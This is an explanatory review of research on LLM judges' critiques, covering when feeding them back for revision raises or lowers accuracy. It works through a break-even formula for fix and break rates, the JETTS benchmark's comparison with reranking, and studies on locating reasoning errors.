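# Why critiques written by LLM judges may fail to improve answers, and how critique quality is measured

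## What is a judge's critique for, and when does revising an answer pay off?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that evaluates another model's answer. Human experts can do this work, but they are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes four common forms for the judge's decision, or verdict: a score on a scale such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, and a selection from a longer list.

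Many judges also write a critique, a comment on what is right or wrong in the answer and how to change it. A developer can pass the critique to the generator, the model that wrote the answer, and ask for a revision, a new answer written with the first answer and the critique as input. The judge then acts as a critic, a term researchers also use for models trained or prompted mainly to write feedback.

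*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two abilities a judge needs when a generator uses its critiques to revise answers. Discrimination is the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and helpfulness is the degree to which a critique leads the generator to a better answer. A judge that discriminates well may still write unhelpful critiques, and revised answers are often no better than the first ones, or worse. In *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), several strong models of 2024 critiqued and corrected their own work, and only OpenAI's o1-mini improved.

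### One pass through the loop

Suppose someone asks for the price of an $80 coat after a 25% discount, with 10% sales tax on the reduced price. The generator writes three steps. Step 1: the discount is $20, so the coat costs $60. Step 2: the tax is 10% of $80, which is $8. Step 3: the customer pays $68. Step 2 is wrong because the tax applies to $60, so the right total is $66.

A judge marks this solution "incorrect". It might write that the approach is sensible but the final figure looks off, so the calculation needs another check. That critique is true but nearly useless, because it doesn't identify the error. The generator may recheck the sum, confirm that 60 plus 8 makes 68, and return the same answer, or it may change something that was right, such as the discount. A precise critique would point out that step 2 takes the tax on the original $80, that the tax on $60 is $6, and that step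 3 needs redoing with that figure.

Both critiques come with the same verdict. *CyberCorrect* (2026) similarly contrasts telling a model that its arithmetic in step 3 is wrong with asking it to check its answer.

Revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the generator had written $66 at first, a mistaken judge might have objected that the tax applies to the full price, and a generator that followed the critique would have changed the total to $68. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this danger with a sequence in which the judge rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the judge then accepts the broken version.

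### Three uses for the loop

The most direct use of a judge's critique is to improve answers at run time. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent built at Google DeepMind. Aletheia cycles between a generator, a verifier and a reviser until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Some of the benefit comes from the verdict alone, because Aletheia can decline to answer when the verifier rejects its work. Anthropic has similarly paired a generator agent with an evaluator agent to build software applications.

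Developers also use the loop to produce training data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the basic unit as a triple of input, critique and revised output. Early studies discarded the critique and trained only on the revised output. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the generator learns from its own revisions so that it can later do as well without feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model also learns to predict the critique itself, on the grounds that a comment pinpointing a mistake carries far more information than a single score. Bad critiques do less harm in training when an answer key exists, because developers can check the revisions against it. Xi and colleagues, for instance, filtered their starting data by whether the revision was correct.

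A third use is to help people oversee AI systems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model to write comments on code for human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, partly because they often deleted its comments. A generator in an automatic loop may not filter out bad comments the way reviewers did, and at run time there is no answer key to show when a revision has made the answer worse.

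### The break-even condition

How much damage can a run-time system afford? Let *a* be the share of questions that the generator answers correctly at first. Let the fix rate *F* be the share of wrong answers that become right after revision, and the break rate *B* the share of right answers that become wrong. A share 1 − *a* of the answers start out wrong, and revision rescues a fraction *F* of them. A share *a* start out right, and revision loses a fraction *B* of those. Hence:

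change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*F* − *aB*

Revision raises accuracy only if *F*/*B* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.8, the fix rate must be more than four times the break rate.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the equation is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions marked right or wrong in the same way before and after revision. The ratio of fix rate to break rate needed to break even is 3 at a first-answer accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, accuracy falls if the model breaks more than one in nineteen of its right answers, even if it fixes every wrong one. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) gives a break-even ratio of nine at 90%, so accuracy still falls if a model changes its wrong answers at only twice the rate of its right ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most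 for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

A fix rate above the break rate is therefore not evidence that accuracy improved. Reitich had Llama 3.2, a small open model, re-solve 500 arithmetic problems after reading a Mistral model's worked solution. A worked solution is a stronger intervention than a critique, but fixes and breaks are counted the same way. Llama fixed 32 of 81 wrong answers (40%) and broke 114 of 419 right ones (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

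Scoring errors can also distort these rates. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, show that a scoring program often marks an answer wrong because it cannot find the final answer in the text. A revision that only restates the same result in a form the program can read then counts as a fix. Such format effects outweighed real changes of answer in the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, mostly with small open models.

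### When the judge decides which answers to revise

Most systems do not revise everything. They send an answer back only when the judge flags it as wrong, and this splits each rate in two. Let *t* be the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and *f* the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Let *u* be the share of flagged wrong answers that the revision repairs, and *b* the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Then *F* = *tu* and *B* = *fb*, and:

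change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*tu* − *afb*

Chen and colleagues derive the same expression for a model that revises only when its confidence is low. Wu and colleagues base their analysis of repair loops on the same four kinds of error.

Suppose a generator has *a* = 0.8, a judge has *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.2, and *u* and *b* are both 0.3. Over 1,000 questions, the loop runs as follows.

| | Wrong at first | Right at first |
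|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 800 |
| Answers the judge flags | 140 | 160 |
| Answers the revision changes | 42 repaired | 48 spoiled |

The judge gives the correct verdict on 780 of the 1,000 answers, or 78%, but the loop still lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. More than half of the answers the judge flagged were already correct. The 78% also makes the judge look slightly better than it is, since a judge that approved every answer would score 80% on this set and would not lower accuracy.

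If the verdicts stay the same but better critiques raise *u* to 0.5, revision repairs 70 answers and still spoils 48, so accuracy rises by 2.2 points.

Better verdicts also help, though some improvements help more than others. If the judge caught every wrong answer while *f* stayed at 0.2 and *u* at 0.3, the gain would be only 1.2 points. Halving the false alarms instead would gain 1.8 points. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports false alarms in practice. Models checking their own work failed to recognise right answers, and over several rounds they broke more answers than they fixed.

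Making the generator follow critiques more often does not by itself remove the loss. If it acts twice as often on both sound and unsound critiques, *u* and *b* both double, and so does the loss. To turn the loss into a gain, *u* has to rise relative to *b*, so the generator must respond differently to real and invented errors. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that training on critiques can instead make models more likely to follow them indiscriminately.

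Running the loop again doesn't help either. Wu and colleagues show that, with constant rates, repeated repair moves accuracy toward a fixed level, whatever the starting point. In the notation used here, that level is *F*/(*F* + *B*). For the judge in the table it is about 78%, below the generator's initial 80%; with *u* at 0.5 it is about 85%. If the judge is weak or its error rates drift, the share of answers it accepts can keep rising while the share that are correct falls.

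Constant rates are a simplification, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because hard questions differ from easy ones. A judge that becomes stricter will flag subtler errors but may have less useful feedback on them, so *t* can rise while *u* falls. Each rate also depends on both the judge and the generator. In Reitich's figures, the break rate dropped from 27% to 6% when the two models swapped roles and Mistral re-solved the problems after reading Llama's solutions.

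### Reranking, the rival method

A developer could spend the money for a critique and a revision on generating new answers instead. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) describes reranking, also known as best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes several independent answers, a judge or other scoring model rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This method doesn't need a critique because no answer is revised.

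The break-even point is much easier to reach with reranking than with revision. With two samples, the judge's choice matters only when one is right and the other wrong. Picking at random would give the generator's ordinary accuracy, so reranking improves accuracy whenever the judge picks the right sample in more than half of these pairs. The judge in the table would pick correctly in 75% of them if it broke ties at random. If the two samples were independent, accuracy would rise from 80% to 88%, using the same verdicts that lowered it under revision. Real samples are not independent, because a generator tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions, so the real gain is smaller, but it remains positive as long as the judge beats chance on the pairs that differ.

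Comparisons at equal compute have tended to favour sampling over revision. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) counts a critique plus a revision as two generations. In its tests on video captions, best-of-N gave the best results for the same number of generations. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer among fresh samples and needs no judge. With the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, revision improved individual solutions by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and about half of all first revisions repeated the old text exactly. On five competition-level mathematics benchmarks, voting matched or beat every method that used revision when all had the largest compute budget tested. The model was prompted to correct its solutions directly, with no outside judge, so the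 result is evidence about revision in general more than about judges' critiques.

Choosing among sampled answers doesn't help if none of them is right. Long proofs are the obvious case, since one gap can invalidate an otherwise good attempt. For the hardest problems, the system described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines selection with revision. In each of up to 16 rounds, it keeps the 64 best-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight critiques, preferably ones that report a problem, and writes a revision for every pair. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That is strong evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed and how much the selection did.

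### What a judge leaderboard measures

Reranking needs only verdicts, and the usual tests of judges score only verdicts, so a judge can rank high on them without writing a critique. RewardBench and JudgeBench, two widely used tests, present pairs of answers and count how often the judge prefers the better one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that 32 judges scored between 54% and 84% on JudgeBench. The judges it adds to the panel write a short justification before their verdict, but only the verdict counts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) runs judges on both sets with no written reasons, only a verdict and a probability for each option.

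In the formula's terms, a test of right-or-wrong verdicts measures *t* and *f*, and a test on pairs measures something closely related. Neither measures *u* or *b*, and a correct verdict is a poor proxy for them. Tang and colleagues had people grade critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that rates a critique by its verdict, and found that 26% of the critiques had the correct verdict but were still of low quality. Measuring *u* and *b* requires giving the critiques to a generator and grading its revised answers. JETTS, a 2025 benchmark that tests judges on both reranking and revision, does this in part.

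## Do judges' critiques improve answers in practice?

Judges' critiques mostly failed to improve answers in the JETTS benchmark, introduced in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce, ICML 2025). The researchers tested ten judges on up to three tasks each: reranking finished answers, steering an answer line by line while the generator writes it, and writing critiques for revision. They called the critiques "currently ineffective in guiding the generator towards better responses". That conclusion dates from April 2025 and concerns open judges with at most 70 billion parameters.

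### How JETTS runs a revision

The benchmark draws almost 6,000 questions from eight datasets. The maths problems come from GSM8K, CHAMP and the hardest level of MATH. The programming tasks come from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, and count as solved if the code passes a set of tests. The other two datasets, IFEval and AlpacaEval, cover instruction following. IFEval uses a program to check whether the answer obeys the instructions. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether the answer is better than one GPT-4 Turbo generated.

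Only six of the ten judges can both rate a single answer and explain the rating. They are SFR-Judge (8, 12 and 70 billion parameters), Prometheus 2 (7B and 8x7B) and Themis 8B. The generators in the revision test are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B.

In each run, the generator first writes a greedy answer, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. The judge rates this answer and explains the rating. The generator then receives the question, its answer, the rating and the explanation, and either revises the answer or replies that no revision is needed. A revised answer goes back to the judge, and the cycle can repeat for up to nine revisions. Finally, the judge picks the best of all the answers, including the first, and JETTS scores that pick.

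For reranking, the generator adds nine random samples to the same greedy answer, and the same judge picks the best of the ten.

Zhou and colleagues require revision to beat both simpler options, which are reranking with the same judge and leaving the greedy answer alone. Their effective improvement ratio is the smaller of two ratios:

effective improvement ratio = min(revision / reranking, revision / greedy answer)

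Each term is a score on one dataset, such as accuracy. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B revised its MATH answers using critiques from SFR-Judge 70B, accuracy rose from 24.7% for the greedy answers to 29.8%. Reranking with the same judge reached 36.7%. Revised accuracy is 0.81 times the reranked accuracy and 1.21 times the greedy accuracy, so the effective ratio is 0.81, even though revision raised accuracy by about five points.

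### What Zhou and colleagues found

All six judges averaged below 1 across the datasets and generators, from 0.941 for SFR-Judge 8B to 0.996 for Themis. The largest losses were in instruction following, at up to 10%. On each dataset, revision beat either reranking or the greedy answer, but it never beat both by a meaningful margin.

That last result is an average over judges, and a few individual combinations of judge and model did beat both reranking and the initial answers. With critiques from SFR-Judge 70B, Llama 3.1 8B solved 36.3% of the CHAMP problems, against 34.1% with reranking and 29.3% in its initial answers. But CHAMP has only 270 problems, so the lead over reranking is about six problems.

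Most runs used few rounds of revision. Llama 3.1 8B revised more than the other generators, and it tended either to revise very little or to use all nine rounds. Even for this generator, the judge chose the first answer as the final one more often than any other answer.

Revision also gave the judge a correct answer to choose on fewer problems. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its MATH answers using critiques from SFR-Judge 70B, the first answer and its revisions included a correct one for 32% of the problems, compared with 53% for the ten answers used for reranking. Revisions tend to stay close to the first answer, so they seldom contain a solution that the first attempt missed.

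### What the judges wrote

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 critiques alongside the answers and found two common failures. In one, the judge praised a wrong answer for its style. For example, one MATH problem was to count the squares in a 5 × 5 grid that contain the centre square. The correct answer is 19, but Qwen 2.5 72B answered 14 because it counted four 3 × 3 squares instead of nine. SFR-Judge 70B called the solution clear, concise and easy to follow, and said it counted the squares of each size accurately. The revision process then stopped, leaving the error uncorrected.

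In the other failure, the judge criticized a correct answer for something trivial. Llama 3.1 8B correctly calculated a cosine as −24/25. SFR-Judge 70B described the answer as accurate but criticized it for taking more steps than necessary. The example covers six rounds of revision, which could not improve the result because it was already correct.

In the grid example, the judge missed the error and so could not explain it, which is a failure of discrimination as much as of helpfulness. In the cosine example, the judge recognised that the answer was right, but its comment still invited a change. A system that revises only the answers its judge rejects would have withheld that comment, but JETTS passed on every critique and let the generator decide whether to revise the answer.

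The judges' instructions may also have contributed. The prompt that Zhou and colleagues print for SFR-Judge calls for comprehensive feedback on the response's quality, followed by a score from 1 to 5, but not for advice on correcting the answer. JETTS therefore tests comments that a judge writes to justify a rating, and the same model might write more useful ones if asked how to correct the answer.

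### Why the best ranker gets a poor revision score

The leaderboard seems to show a gap between how well judges rank answers and how well they critique them. SFR-Judge 70B, the best reranker of the six, scores 0.951 on revision, while Themis, the worst reranker, has the highest revision score, 0.996. In the table below, a reranking score of 0 means the judge's picks are as accurate as the greedy answers, and 1 means the judge picks a right answer whenever there is one. The last column averages the revision-to-greedy ratios that Zhou and colleagues publish for the 32 combinations of dataset and generator, and excludes reranking.

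| Judge | Reranking | Effective improvement ratio | Revision / greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 | 1.029 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 | 0.988 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 | 0.995 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 | 0.994 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 | 1.002 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

The effective ratio falls almost steadily as reranking improves. Much of this pattern arises because the ratio compares each judge's revisions with its own reranking, which sets a higher baseline for better rankers. Themis has a low baseline because its reranking is usually worse than the greedy answer. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, Themis's critiques raised accuracy from 24.7% to 26.4%. SFR-Judge 70B's critiques produced a larger gain, but its effective ratio was 0.81, compared with 1.07 for Themis.

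A judge could even top the leaderboard without improving any answers. If its critiques never prompted a revision, the final answer would always be the greedy one, and the second ratio would be 1. If it also ranked badly, the first ratio would never be smaller than the second, and its effective ratio would be 1.000. Themis came close to this in some cases. On BigCodeBench, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 45.53% of the tasks both at first and after its last revision, and a perfect selector choosing among all the versions would have solved the same share.

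Taking the smaller ratio before averaging lowers the scores further. Suppose a judge's two ratios are 1.02 and 0.98 on one dataset, and 0.98 and 1.02 on another. Each ratio averages 1.00, but the smaller one is 0.98 both times, so the judge scores 0.98. Random variation alone can therefore lower a harmless judge's score below 1.

Without reranking, SFR-Judge 70B is the best critic of the six, improving on the greedy answer by about 3% on average. Almost all of this gain comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved by about 10% on average, while the three larger generators improved by 0.4%. Little of the improvement on MATH depended on the judge's final pick, since Llama's last revisions alone reached 28.5%. A large judge's critiques therefore did help a much smaller generator, though the leaderboard score doesn't show this.

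Even leaving reranking aside, critiques from the 8B and 12B versions of SFR-Judge also lowered every generator's score on MBPP+ by 6 to 15%. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, solved 54.5% of the tasks before receiving the 8B judge's critiques and 46.3% after.

The loss in instruction following is harder to interpret. It comes from AlpacaEval and appears only in the comparison with reranking. On IFEval, revision roughly matched both reranking and the greedy answer. GPT-4 Turbo scores AlpacaEval, so with reranking, one LLM judge picks the answer and another grades it. If both are biased toward the same features, such as a certain format, reranking will look better than it is. JETTS doesn't test this, but the explanation is consistent with the lack of a similar loss on IFEval, which a program scores.

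With SFR-Judge 70B, reranking beat revision in 20 of the 32 combinations, so a developer who has that judge would usually get better answers by using it to rank samples than to guide revisions. The two methods used different amounts of compute, though. Both allowed ten answers, but revision often stopped after a round or two, and it needed a critique for every round. JETTS also doesn't test revision without a critique, or report how many answers each judge's critiques fixed and how many they broke.

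### Studies that compare revision only with the first answer

Three months after JETTS, a new judge produced better results. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained judges from Qwen 2.5 models and gave the 7B version's critiques to three small generators. They also gave the generators critiques from RISE-Judge, a rival of the same size that also derives from Qwen 2.5. Each score below is the average of three chat benchmarks (AlignBench, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard) on a scale of 0 to 100.

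| Generator | First answers | With RISE-Judge's critiques | With CompassJudger-2's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 35.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| InternLM3 8B | 58.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

CompassJudger-2's critiques improved all three generators on all three benchmarks. RISE-Judge's critiques left Llama about where it was and made the other two worse.

These gains are consistent with JETTS. The two studies have one generator and one benchmark in common, Llama 3.1 8B and AlpacaEval. With that pairing, CompassJudger-2's critiques raised the win rate from 28.0% to 30.7%. In JETTS, critiques raised it from 27.3% to between 28.7% and 33.3%, depending on the judge. JETTS counts most of these cases as failures because reranking did better, reaching 40.6% with SFR-Judge 70B. Zhang and colleagues did not test reranking, so their study can't show whether CompassJudger-2's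 critiques would have been worth using instead of reranking. They also didn't test revision without a critique, but the comparison with RISE-Judge partly makes up for that. The generators were the same with both judges, so the difference in results must come from what the judges wrote.

RISE-Judge is also an example of a judge that does well on a verdict test but writes unhelpful critiques. It scored 88.2% on RewardBench, close to CompassJudger-2's 91.0% and well above the 79.7% of plain Qwen 2.5 7B, but its critiques made Qwen 2.5 7B's answers worse. The gap between the two judges was wider on JudgeBench, a harder test, where RISE-Judge scored 40.5% and CompassJudger-2 scored 63.1%. RISE-Judge's critiques may have been unhelpful because its training damaged other skills, such as following instructions. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, it scored 44.2%, compared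 with 73.2% for plain Qwen 2.5 7B and 74.5% for CompassJudger-2. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether getting worse at following instructions also makes a model's critiques less usable.

In an older experiment, the effect depended on the kind of task. *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) trained a judge with 6 billion parameters and had ChatGPT revise its answers using critiques from that judge, GPT-4 or ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 then scored the answers out of 10. The trained judge's critiques raised the average from 6.39 to 6.53, and GPT-4's raised it to 6.55. ChatGPT's own critiques lowered it to 6.30, consistent with the poor results of most self-critiquing models in RealCritic.

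The average gain was small, but scores in individual categories changed more, in both directions. The trained judge's critiques raised scores on questions needing professional knowledge from 5.82 to 6.77. Scores fell in logic, mathematics and advanced Chinese understanding, and Ke and colleagues found misleading critiques of the reasoning when they read the failed cases. GPT-4's critiques lowered the logic score even more, from 5.32 to 4.46, although GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more often than any other judge in the study. Ke and colleagues report no margins of error for the category scores, so the smaller differences may be noise. The models are also several generations old, so the result is mainly an early sign that judges can improve open-ended writing and harm reasoning.

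### When a revision improves one measure and worsens another

Many tasks have no single right answer, and on these, whether a critique appears to help or hurt can depend on the measure. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) had language models list the weaknesses of papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They compared each list with the limitations that the papers' authors had admitted and those that peer reviewers had raised. GPT-4o mini judged the lists, and whenever it rated one below 8 out of 10, the generator received its feedback and rewrote the list.

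With Llama 3 8B as the generator, feedback raised precision (the share of listed weaknesses that matched a known one) from 36.6% to 44.8% but lowered recall (the share of known weaknesses that the list covered) from 66.5% to 53.8%. Al Azher and colleagues explain that the model refined its existing points and stopped searching for new ones. They consider recall more reliable because a weakness missing from the reference list may still be real. By that measure, feedback made the lists worse, leaving them below the 62.0% recall that Llama reached with a single plain prompt. The harmonic mean of precision and recall barely changed, rising from about 47% to 49%.

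GPT-4o mini did better as a generator. The study used four agents with different roles, such as extracting admitted limitations or imitating a peer reviewer, and rated each on four qualities. One round of feedback raised 15 of the 16 ratings, but a second round lowered 12 of them. GPT-4o mini also wrote the feedback and gave the ratings, so some of the first-round gains may come from the model learning to produce what it rates highly.

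### Tests with newer and stronger judges

Few tests from 2026 use frontier models as judges, and none appears to repeat JETTS's comparison of revision and reranking. The clearest figures come from programming. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 review their own code and each other's.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken |
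|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Review by Claude raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's code by 18.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's review of its own code raised it by 12.9. Claude wrote better code to begin with, and review by GPT-5.5 made that code significantly worse. So review by a frontier model can bring a large gain, but it can also do net harm when the drafts are already good. The sample was too small to establish a difference between the two mixed pairings (Claude reviewing GPT-5.5 and the reverse) in a direct comparison. These results measure the review step as a whole, so they don't separate the value of a reviewer's comments from its skill as a programmer.

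Revision with feedback also beat revision without it in *Vibe Patenting* (2026), which had a model draft patents for nine inventions and revise them over four rounds. At the model's lowest reasoning setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with a judge's feedback and to 6.33 with a generic instruction to revise. The generic instruction therefore produced about 70% of the improvement seen with feedback, and about half at the highest setting. An LLM judge gave all of these scores, and the study warns against assuming that professionals would see equal gains. The judge scored the quality of figures 2.61 points higher than patent attorneys did.

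The choice of scoring judge can matter even more. *RAudit* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 score the same responses from five models to 1,000 questions about cause and effect. By GPT-4o's scores, critiques had a net benefit for four of the five models. With GPT-5.2's scores, three of the five moved to a different category in the study's scheme, which separates models that evaluate a critique from models that simply accept it. Gains scored by an LLM, as in the chat benchmarks above, therefore call for more caution than gains measured by running code or checking an answer key.

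A stronger judge doesn't help much if it lacks the information it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what judges could see on seven benchmarks. When judges did not see the material an answer had to respect, such as the constraints in an instruction, revision based on their feedback left answers worse than at the start, both in instruction following and in question answering. In instruction following, the loss grew with every round and persisted when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. The three judges differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17, but what a judge saw mattered more than which judge it was. The amount of feedback can matter too. In translation, *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) found that brief feedback did less damage than detailed feedback with the same score and main recommendation.

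## Why can a judge recognise a bad answer and still fail to say what is wrong with it?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured the gap between a model's ability to recognise a bad answer and its ability to say what is wrong with it. They wanted models to point out flaws that human reviewers would otherwise miss, and a model that can tell an answer is bad but can't explain why is of little use for that.

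### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five language models of increasing capability. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Each model also learned to predict whether a summary had flaws, to write critiques and to revise. Because each model learned every task, a gap between two of its abilities couldn't come from a difference in knowledge between models.

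There is no direct way to compare the quality of a summary with that of a prediction or a critique. The researchers therefore measured how good the model's answers become when each ability does the choosing:

- Generation (G) is the quality of a single answer, with no choice involved.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to have flaws.
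- Critique (C) is the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

One measure of quality was the win rate against an ordinary answer from the same model. G always scores 50% on this measure, and perfectly choosing the better of two answers would score 75%.

The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C. A positive CD gap means the model detects some bad answers without naming a flaw that a person accepts.

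Saunders and colleagues also used four tasks on which a program could check both answers and critiques. The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the models could do the task at all, but the CD gap varied:

| Task | What a critique must name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | A condition the answer violates | Positive |
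| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | A wrongly answered question and its answer | Negative |
| Alphabetising words | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Negative, according to an appendix |

The negative gaps probably come from the scoring. The person or program checking the critiques discards invalid ones, so a model can guess at flaws, while the discriminator gets no such help. This makes the positive gap on summaries stronger evidence. Even when people saw eight critiques of each answer, choosing by critique still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. The test was also easier than revision, since a critique had to name a real flaw but not say how to fix it.

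Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they were also better discriminators, and the CD gap on summaries stayed about the same at every size. The gap may have shrunk on most of the other tasks, but it widened on reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues suspect that it is hardest to close on realistic tasks, where a discriminator can use clues that don't correspond to any flaw. For instance, it might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries tend to be poor.

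### Using the critiques for revision

The same models then revised their own summaries, with or without a critique. A revision replaced the original only if the model's discriminator preferred it. Revising with a single critique worked no better than revising without one. Critiques helped when the model wrote several and used its own helpfulness rating to pick the best, and choosing from more critiques helped more. The smallest models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision.

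However, selecting critiques takes compute. Revising with the best of several critiques did about as well as picking the best of eight fresh answers. Writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best looked stronger than either, though the results were noisy. The discriminator chooses among those revisions, so the flaw never has to be described. JETTS found a similar pattern three years later, with reranking usually beating critique-guided revision.

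### Finding the error is harder than knowing there is one

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides correction into three tasks: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and producing a corrected solution. A right-or-wrong verdict covers only detection, and a coin toss would get it right half of the time. Guessing which of ten steps is the first wrong one would succeed one time in ten, and the judge would still have to explain what that step should have been.

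In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to locate mistakes separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, with the first mistake, if any, marked in each. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, found the exact location, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 53% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 15%.

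The models appeared much better at judging whether an answer was right than at locating mistakes. On word sorting, GPT-4 Turbo matched the marked location in 33% of cases but scored 87 out of 100 for telling right answers from wrong ones (on F1, which combines precision and recall). The 87 overstates how well the models judged answers, because 85% of the answers were wrong and a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78.

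To test correction, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. The model kept the steps before it, wrote a different version of the wrong step and continued from there. As a control, they repeated this with a random location.

| Task | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, true location | Break rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
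| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Closing brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Giving the model the true location of a mistake, without describing the mistake, raised the fix rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. Some correct answers became wrong because their reasoning contained a slip. In one example, the model had dropped a word from its list at step 4 but still given the correct final order. The rates at which correct answers became wrong are rough, since four of the tasks had only 45 correct answers each.

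Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. Their figures only partly support this, because most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the mistake's true location. The break-even condition also applies. At the rates for the shuffled objects task, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

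Later work suggests that locating an error is hard even when an answer is obviously wrong. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models the reference solution to a maths problem, which is enough to show that a student's final answer is wrong. The models still struggled to find the step where the student first made a mistake.

A critique can also name a real fault and leave the answer no better, because other faults remain. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a request was denied, in cases where there was more than one reason. Three LLM judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct. Those ratings barely predicted whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the judges directly whether the change would get the request approved worked far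 better, and one judge, Luna, scored 0.97. A judge may therefore do better when asked whether a comment would fix the answer than when asked whether the comment is true.

### Right verdicts from surface cues

A judge can also reach the right verdict without finding any error in the losing answer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. One answer exceeded the limit and never named the app. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the other answer. The larger model, o3, pointed out the excess length and the missing name. o3-mini instead praised the better answer for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. A generator revising the losing answer based on o3-mini's comment might add a heading and some emoji but leave the ads too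 long.

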